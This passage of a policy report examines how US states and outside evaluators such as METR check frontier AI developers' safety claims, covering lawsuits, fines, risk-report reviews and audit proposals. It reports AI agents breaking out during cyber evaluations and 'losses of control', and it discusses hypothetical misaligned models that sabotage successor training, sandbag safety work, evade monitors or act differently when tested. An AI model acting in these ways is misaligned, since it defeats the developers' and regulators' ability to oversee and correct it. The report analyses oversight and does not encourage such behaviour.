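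The investigation also had to rely on OpenAI for records. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that the company withheld details of "the full universe of incidents". These are the state's allegations, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Still, the state learned about the 80 losses of control by asking, and a judge can now order OpenAI to produce more.

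### Two states' staff

New York is building its system almost from scratch, with a new office called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, a little over three months before the law takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1.

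A week later James announced a separate enforcement team in the attorney general's office, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's economic justice division, will lead the unit, which was still hiring in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Neither office appears to have announced its planned staff size or budget.

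New York's funding arrangement is better than most. The Department of Financial Services will divide the cost of running the system among the large developers, so DIGIT won't have to compete with schools and hospitals for money every year. If DIGIT needed 30 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $7.5 million. Five companies splitting this equally would each pay $1.5 million, which is more than the maximum fine for a first violation. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience overseeing companies that know far more about their business than any inspector does.

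DIGIT can also write rules and require further reports or publications, including information about what happened after an incident. It could use these powers to ask for more of the evidence behind a summary. But its first annual report is not due until January 2028, and its first hire is a compliance lawyer. It will also need engineers to evaluate what developers submit.

California's SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, but there seems to be no public figure for the staff or money the state has assigned to it. The OpenAI complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, and they may well have other cases. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is used to dealing with earthquakes and wildfires. The office can alert other agencies quickly, but nothing suggests that its staff could work out from a two-page report why an agent escaped.

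### Ten minutes of sales

A $1 million fine is 0.002% of a year's sales for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. The company takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes.

| Penalty | Share of $50 billion | Time to take in the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, the maximum for one violation in California | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes |
| $3 million, the maximum for a repeat violation in New York | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
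| $12 million, if a California court fined OpenAI separately for each of the 12 missing tiers | 0.024% | 2 hours |
| $365,000, for a year without registering in New York | 0.0007% | 4 minutes |

The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion. For the smallest company that counts as large, with annual revenue just over $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of revenue.

The fine also looks small next to the cost of obeying. If a new model adds 1% to the revenue of a company that makes $50 billion a year, each day of delay costs the company nearly $1.4 million in revenue. A company that weighed only the fine against that loss would release the model and pay, even if it was certain to get caught.

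The Unfair Competition Law has an even lower rate, $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but how a judge counts violations can matter far more than the rate. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two OpenAI entities could owe up to $200,000 each. If a court counted every customer who had relied on a misleading promise, and there were a million of them, each entity could owe up to $2.5 billion.

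Even a small fine can influence a company, because the state has to sue to impose it, and a lawsuit can make internal messages public and force executives to testify. If a court finds that a developer misled people about safety, a bank or hospital may choose a similar model from another developer. Other states and injured parties may also use the evidence in their own cases, although private citizens can't sue under either AI law.

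Investors are another reason, especially for companies that want to go public. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* points out that Florida sued, partly over children's use of ChatGPT, weeks before OpenAI was expected to file for a public offering. Companies have to tell prospective shareholders about serious legal risks, and an unresolved case about whether a company can control its own models is awkward to explain.

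These pressures are hard to measure, and Gallagher doubts that a $1 million penalty deters companies worth hundreds of billions. But Gallagher's example suggests that these companies do pay attention to the law. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic would have had little reason to write a second, less detailed document if it had thought the law would never matter. The threat of enforcement seems to have made the company careful about what it promised, although the law allowed it to promise less.

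## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report: how far an outsider can check a developer's case

State lawyers who enforce what developers write will sometimes need someone who can judge whether a written safety argument is sound. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, has reviewed several such arguments for Anthropic. On October 20, 2026, it published one of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

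Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of their alignment training or the safeguards around them. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

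### The case Anthropic made

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. This matters most inside the company, where models write code and help build their successors. A misaligned model might hide a flaw in the next model's training, or deliberately do slightly worse work when asked to help with safety research.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section focuses on Mythos 5 and a model called only "Model 2". It makes eight claims, most of which belong to one of three lines of defense.

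Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. A model with bad intentions but without this ability would fail or get caught.

The second line of defense is that the models are unlikely to have bad intentions. Anthropic says it expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, so that the model has the wrong goals almost everywhere, or it could appear only in certain situations. Anthropic considers severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found "very unlikely". It bases this on its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, on how it trained these models, and on its tests of their behavior.

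Anthropic's third defense is that it would probably catch or stop a model that tried something harmful. Automated monitors read records of what models have done, while sandboxes, classifiers and reviews of proposed code changes can block an action. Monitoring after the fact works for only some threats. If a monitor flags a bad code change the next morning, engineers can undo it, but they can't recall a copy of the model's weights that left the company overnight.

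The two remaining claims are that Anthropic has thought of the important dangers, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building a misaligned model.

Anthropic's argument is weakest for unknown pervasive misalignment. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from such misalignment, compared with "likely" for known or context-dependent misalignment. The argument therefore depends heavily on unknown pervasive misalignment being very unlikely, but METR did not think the evidence could confidently rule misalignment out.

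Anthropic's conclusion that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely also combines weaker claims. Anthropic says that two of its four kinds of evidence make this misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely". Four modest pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose the odds of severe hidden misalignment start at one to four, and each piece of evidence alone would cut them to a third. If the four are independent, together they divide the odds by 81, and the probability falls to about 0.3%. But if they share a weakness, such as the possibility that the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, all four may lower the odds little more than one would, and one alone leaves a probability of nearly 8%. A reviewer needs to ask how each piece of evidence could be wrong, and whether the same mistake would undermine the others.

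### The same answer for different reasons

METR and Anthropic both call the risk low but disagree about the reasons. A simple formula shows why that disagreement matters. The risk is roughly C × M × F, where C is the chance that a model could cause a catastrophe if it tried and nothing stopped it, M is the chance that it would try, and F is the chance that monitoring and other barriers would fail. The numbers in this table are invented.

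| | Reader who trusts alignment and monitoring (M = 5%, F = 30%) | Reader who doubts both (M = 50%, F = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's model (C = 0.1%) | 0.0015% | 0.045% |
| A more capable successor (C = 20%) | 0.3% | 9% |

Both readers can call the risk from today's model low, although their estimates differ by a factor of 30. When the successor arrives, they disagree about whether its risk is small or an emergency. If a regulator had asked METR only whether the risk was low, METR would have said yes, and the regulator would not have learned about this disagreement.

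A conclusion based on a model's limited capability also goes out of date quickly when time horizons double every few months, and METR published its review about three months after the date it covered.

The three factors also affect each other. A misaligned model would have a reason to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, so the estimate of C is less reliable if M is high. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem by listing, among the limitations of its argument, that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that evaluation awareness may be more common.

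### What the reviewers saw

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before October 15, when Anthropic announced better access for evaluators. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR made some minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but didn't change its conclusions. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a separate reply.

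METR had used more evidence in some earlier reviews. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and other material for METR's October 2025 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In a March 2026 review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also used its own measurements of the model and preliminary results from tests it had not yet released. Testers can use such results to check a developer's claims about capability independently, but this is much harder when only the developer has the model.

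Reading a single internal document changed METR's opinion of the monitoring. Someone who read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring and had no way to discover the mistake. They would also have struggled to judge how much the conclusion depended on the monitoring working well.

The public version did contain embarrassing disclosures, several of which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. Agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions, and Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behavior during a production training run. These disclosures alone would have made a careful reader doubt how well the company followed its own procedures. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them, but the withheld examples show that even an unusually candid public document can give too favorable an impression.

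### A fourth incident

Preparing for an outside review can also expose problems. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins it had found by searching about 141,000 records of cyber evaluations. The search had missed a set of records, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

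Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

No human team could repeat this search by reading. At one record a minute, the flagged records alone would take about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work for one person. Reading a random sample wouldn't help much. If a reviewer read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million unflagged records and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand contained one, which still allows for up to about 472,000 incidents. The reviewer would learn more by planting fake incidents in the records and checking how many the search caught, but that requires access to Anthropic's systems and someone who can design convincing fakes.

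Even when everyone agrees that an incident happened, the developer has an interest in how people interpret it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms of the company, including that it wrote to Congress blaming the break-ins on a misconfigured test instead of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. The test was indeed misconfigured, because the models had been told they had no internet access when they did. But the explanation a reviewer accepts affects whether the incidents count as evidence against the models' alignment.

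### Checking an argument line by line

Five months earlier, in May, METR (2026) had also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and criticized its reasoning when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic argued in that section that its models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

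Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought it showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR's own research had found that people answer this kind of question inaccurately.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up research and add to the danger well before then.

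METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence available since Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR published two versions of the review, one of the report as Anthropic first sent it and one that anticipated corrections to the public version.

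These problems call for different skills. Any patient official with the survey data could find the miscounted answer. Noticing that the whole argument leaves out partial automation takes more experience, and running independent tests takes a technical team. A public body without such a team could still have told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate, but it would have struggled to judge whether the model was dangerous.

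### Better access, more redactions

On November 5, METR published its most thorough work at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 of Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

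Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

METR's review shows how much expertise matters even with good access. In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. An inexperienced inspector might have made it the main finding. But an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up can still wait weeks for computing power, so a researcher who feels 12 times faster does not produce better models 12 times faster.

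Anthropic's public and private reports also differed on how much AI had sped up its research. The public report said in August that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private report gave a central estimate of just under two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was probably true, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that the company was well short of two.

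In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

This time, readers got METR's main conclusions but little of the evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they couldn't see it. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

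Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, responded publicly to this assessment and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

### What a developer can attach to its consent

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the October 15 announcement, Anthropic promised METR nearly the same access as an employee. Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the detailed terms. The table compares them with those of METR's two autumn publications.

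| | October 20 review | November 5 assessment | Terms announced October 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The internal risk report | Internal data, the private risk report and about 15 interviews | Laptops, offices and internal tools |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information | No veto, and redactions only in categories set in advance |
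| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified |

A right to redact can be more or less harmful than it looks in a contract. Anthropic had complete control over the October review and didn't use it, but it used its somewhat narrower rights heavily in November, probably because that assessment contained far more that a competitor would want. The new terms are better, but they still let Anthropic redact information about the design of its models, which could include important evidence. An early test of the terms will be how often METR calls a redaction unjustified, and whether it keeps its access afterward.

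*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for accountants would probably bar people with such close ties from an audit.

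The criticism of METR's independence is fair, but METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in both May and October, which suggests it doesn't simply approve what the company writes. The criticism that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss those inspectors. METR can't make Anthropic fix its monitoring, share a document it has withheld, or delay a model.

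Voluntary reviews also cover only the companies that agree to them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which chose to take part. A company with something to hide could have declined. Except where METR explicitly noted otherwise, redacted information made no important difference to its conclusions, so redactions don't always undermine a review.

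Access alone may not be enough for an outsider to check a developer's case. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against accepted rules, whereas METR has to use its judgment. Cotra therefore wants the evidence published, so that other researchers can dispute that judgment and develop better methods. This seems right for most evidence about alignment, but less convincing for details that would help an attacker or speed up a rival. A public body with a duty of confidentiality could examine those details.

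### Could a public body do the same?

The October review required only one document and three people with the expertise to assess it. The EU's AI Office can probably demand such a document under Article 91, and Anthropic would have no veto over the office's conclusions. AISI and CAISI could ask for it under their agreements. California and New York would have more trouble, because developers have to give them only summaries of their assessments of internal risks. A summary could be accurate and still leave out the examples that changed METR's mind.

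A review as thorough as the November one takes more people. METR spent about 28 person-weeks on one subject at one company. At that rate, a regulator examining three dangers at each of five developers twice a year would need about 840 person-weeks a year, or 19 people working 44 weeks each. That is almost half the AI Office's safety unit, and the estimate doesn't include testing the models.

Recruiting 19 suitable people would be harder than paying for 19 posts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A less experienced team could begin with simpler checks, such as comparing the public and private versions of a report, asking why each missing example was removed from the public one, and recounting the survey answers.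 It would need people as skilled as METR's to decide whether the evidence rules out misalignment, and even they could offer only a best guess.

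## Illinois audits and other plans to use private checkers

A government that can't hire enough people with METR's skills could make developers hire them instead. Illinois is the first US state to require this. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out that the act goes significantly further than the California and New York laws by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party. The bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

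### What an Illinois audit covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of the same companies that California and New York count as large, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

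The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the act. That section imposes much the same duties as the California and New York laws, such as publishing a safety framework and following it. The auditor doesn't have to consider whether the framework is good enough. If Tarnwick's framework promises only that managers will discuss a model's hacking ability before release, Tarnwick might pass the audit by showing the minutes of one meeting.

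Checking compliance is still useful. An auditor who noticed that OpenAI's system cards had no risk tiers could ask for internal records and learn whether staff had ever assigned tiers, which the Midas Project couldn't do from outside. But the duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section of the law, so an auditor could conclude that the audit didn't include those reports. Another provision implies that the drafters expected audits to cover them. Developers have more reason to hide incidents than anything else, so the state should settle this question before 2028.

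Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI has no agreed standards of this kind yet, so each auditor will mostly have to choose its own methods and describe them in its report.

### Who picks the auditor and who reads the report

The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that had once hired such an expert as a consultant might qualify. Illinois doesn't license auditors, and nothing in the act stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the next year.

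The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the act. This access could matter a lot, since one internal document changed METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. However, the act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the models. The developer can also restrict note-taking and make the auditor read everything on the developer's premises.

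The developer receives the finished report and, within 30 days, must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. If officials ask for the full report, the developer may redact that too. Yet the act exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena.

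An unfavorable audit report has no automatic consequence. The developer can ignore the auditor's recommendations and keep selling the model. But the attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, from a developer that breaks its own framework. Because the auditor has to describe every material deviation from the act's requirements, the state could get much of its case from a report the developer paid for. This should make the law easier to enforce than California's, but it also gives the developer a reason to look for an auditor who finds little, and the act has no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

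### Licensed verifiers

*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), a draft bill, would make auditors answer to the federal government. CAISI would license private "independent verification organizations", or verifiers. A firm would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. CAISI could grant a license only if it found every element of the plan adequate.

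Each large developer would hire a licensed verifier to audit it every six months. The verifier would have access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. It would judge whether the developer's framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it, and would report directly to CAISI. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to tell CAISI. As Transformer points out, the developer wouldn't have to carry out the verifier's recommendations, but CAISI would receive the verifier's signed opinion on whether the developer's response was adequate.

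On July 23, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced much of this plan as a separate bill, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two tiers. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit much like the Illinois one. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also need a licensed verifier. Unlike the state laws, the lower tier would cover a company with billions in investment but little revenue. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department, rather than CAISI, would issue the licenses.

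Under the draft, a verifier could lose its license because a model it had checked turned out to be unsafe, even if it had warned the developer. The FRONTIER Act would also correct this bad incentive by letting a verifier keep its license if it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

The bill's test of safety is harder to defend. It defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a developer forecasts $1 trillion in benefits from a model, the model would pass even with a 10% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is $500 billion. A verifier would have to check the forecast of benefits as well as the estimate of risk, and skill in testing models is little help with an economic forecast.

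The federal bill had not moved beyond committee by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a process for recognising equivalent federal requirements, so if the bill became law, a developer might be able to satisfy Illinois by meeting the federal rules. Virginia has also ordered officials to study licensed verifiers, according to DLA Piper (2026).

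### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign them to audits, so that developers would not choose their own auditors. Developers that opted in would fund the system through fees. Auditors would then have less reason to fear that giving a developer bad news would lose them the next contract.

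A two-year experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, published in 2013, provides good evidence that this kind of change works. They studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

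The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the random assignment achieved by itself. The rechecks also depended on pollution being easy to measure a second time, whereas two competent, honest auditors could disagree about whether a model is misaligned. The developer that most needs a strict auditor is also the least likely to join an opt-in system.

### Regulatory markets

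Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious plan in 2023, called "regulatory markets". As Mehta summarises it, licensed private regulators would compete to oversee AI developers, and each developer would choose and pay its regulator. Governments would audit the regulators and set the outcomes they must achieve. The regulators would set the detailed requirements, so they could change a test as soon as it became too easy, without waiting for a legislature.

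Private regulation works best when governments can measure the outcome. If private regulators oversaw self-driving cars, officials could compare crashes per million miles. Catastrophes from frontier models would be much rarer, so a regulator's record would reveal little about its quality. Suppose a good regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year for each developer, and a bad one allows 1%. If each oversees five developers for five years, the good one has about a 98% chance of a clean record (0.999^25) and the bad one about 78% (0.99^25).

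Mehta thinks regulatory markets could work alongside a public coordinator, which would collect reports from all the private regulators and look for risks across the industry. This would help when several developers share a weakness, because each regulator might see it at only one company and mistake it for an isolated fault.

| Plan | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the state must be able to do |
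|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Interpret a redacted report and decide whether to sue |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from licensed firms | The developer | Judge each firm's methods and notice when they become obsolete |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through fees | Set standards for auditors and match them to audits |
| Regulatory markets | The developer, from licensed regulators | The developer | Define measurable outcomes and audit the regulators |

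Illinois needs the least expertise to start its system, but it will also learn the least about whether the audits are any good.

### Are there enough auditors?

Probably very few firms could audit a frontier developer, though nobody seems to have published a count. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article, was written by a member of Fathom, an organisation that says it developed the idea of licensed verifiers. The article supports the federal draft but describes only "a few independent labs" working on measurement and says the science is nowhere near what serious oversight needs.

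The FRONTIER Act appears to have been written with a shortage of verifiers in mind. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one that could take on a client. If no firm qualified, the requirement would never take effect. Illinois, by contrast, requires developers to hire an auditor in 2028 even if no good one is available.

The audits wouldn't need many people. METR spent about 28 person-weeks on one question at Anthropic. If seven developers each needed a yearly audit that took 100 person-weeks, the total would be 700 person-weeks a year, or about 16 people working 44 weeks each. Audits of the same length every six months would need about 32 people.

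Keeping several independent firms in business may be harder. If three firms shared seven clients, each would have two or three, and losing one could cost a firm a third to a half of its audit income. By contrast, a large accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one over a disagreement. Conflicts of interest further limit which auditors a developer can use. Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI in 2025, so Scale could not audit Meta under the Illinois rules.

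Large accounting firms could manage the audits and hire specialists for the technical work. The FRONTIER Act allows a verifier to use subcontractors, but the verifier remains responsible for the result. This arrangement would make auditors less dependent on any one developer. But several auditors might hire the same few specialists, and a mistake by one specialist could then affect the audits of half the industry.

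### How Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of its checking. Boeing paid the salaries of the employees who examined parts of its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX by November 2016. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

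The inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a change to an existing system, and later made it much more powerful. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers said they did not. The FAA lost track of one of the aircraft's most dangerous features partly because it no longer did most of the checking itself.

The House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, examined the pressure on the employees doing the checks. During a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this but didn't tell the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure. The FAA office that supervised roughly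 1,500 of these representatives had about 45 people. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had too few specialists on the project.

Private AI auditors would face some of the same problems. The companies they check would pay them, and a developer could change its model after describing it to them, as Boeing did with MCAS. Officials who only read auditors' reports could also forget how to do an audit, or never learn. Even having expert officials might not be enough, since the House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request.

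But the Boeing employees worked for the manufacturer, so an unwelcome finding could harm their careers there. An outside auditor risks losing a contract, which is easier to survive if it has other clients. However, an outside auditor might never hear of a test like the simulator test, which Boeing's employees could learn about because they worked there.

Aviation also had advantages that AI auditing lacks. The FAA had detailed design rules and decades of accident data. It also had to approve the 737 MAX before the plane could carry passengers, whereas an Illinois developer can release a model without passing its audit. If auditing failed even with those advantages, AI auditors will probably make serious mistakes too. But aviation's generally good safety record shows that delegation can work for long periods.

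Congress kept delegation after the crashes, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with their work. AI laws could copy both rules by letting the state reject a developer's choice of lead auditor and penalising developers that pressure auditors.

### The case for private checkers, and the case against

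The best reason to use private checkers is that they can hire people governments can't. A private firm sets its own salaries and can fill a post without civil service procedures. It can also keep a specialist team busy, such as one that studies attacks on power grids, by sending it to several developers in turn. In the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the sponsors call private verifiers "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Private verifiers could plausibly change a test faster, but one that needed CAISI's approval for every element of its plan could lose some of that speed.

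Private firms may also be harder for politicians to silence. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will make federal agencies less independent, and CAISI's recent experience supports that concern. The White House can remove one director and halt one agency's reports, but it would have more trouble doing the same to five firms. It could still pressure them through the officials who issue their licenses.

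The most serious objection is that developers will shop for lenient auditors. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. One firm might interpret "severe risk" strictly and another leniently, and the second will win more contracts if developers choose their own auditors. Auditors can also come to see problems the way a client does after years of working with its staff. The clearinghouse deals with shopping for auditors better than licensing does, and rotating auditors regularly would help with the second problem.

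Fear of lawsuits makes accountants more careful, but verifiers would have less reason to fear them under the draft federal act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, verifiers would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Some protection is reasonable, because few firms could insure themselves against a billion-dollar catastrophe. A narrower rule could protect verifiers that had done competent work but leave negligent ones open to claims.

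A government also has to be able to judge how good its auditors are, and it can't do this just by reading their reports. Officials could repeat some audits themselves, or, with a developer's consent, plant known faults in its records and count how many the auditor finds. If seven developers each had two audits a year, a public team would need about 300 person-weeks, or seven people, to repeat three of the 14 audits in full, compared with 32 people to do them all. But those seven would have to be at least as good as the auditors they were checking.

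## The pay gap and what adequate staffing would cost

The people a government would need to check its auditors could probably earn several times more at a developer. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that technical workers at top AI companies could easily get seven-figure pay packages. A few got hundreds of millions of dollars, but no testing body needs to hire them. A package of $1 million is a better comparison, although it describes well-paid staff at the richest companies, and a junior tester may earn much less.

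### What the three bodies offer

The table converts pounds and euros at the rates Transformer used, about $1.35 and $1.18.

| Post | Advertised pay | In dollars | Share of a $1 million package |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, frontier model assessor, February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 | the same | 12–20% |
| AISI, red team researcher or engineer, September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | $88,000–$196,000 | 9–20% |
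| AI Office, various posts, 2025 | not given in euros | $55,000–$120,000 | 6–12% |
| European Commission, contract policy officer, May 2026 | €4,449–€5,034 a month | $63,000–$71,000 a year | 6–7% |

The CAISI figures come from NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, and the AISI figures from the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement. The last row comes from the European Commission's *Policy Officer* (2026). That post is in another department, but in the same staff group as the technology specialists the AI Office is now recruiting. An experienced specialist might start on higher pay.

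Benefits narrow the gap a little. EU staff pay very little tax, and AISI adds 28.97% of base salary to its employees' pensions. That pension contribution is worth about £21,600 a year to AISI's highest-paid researchers, whose base salary is £74,605.

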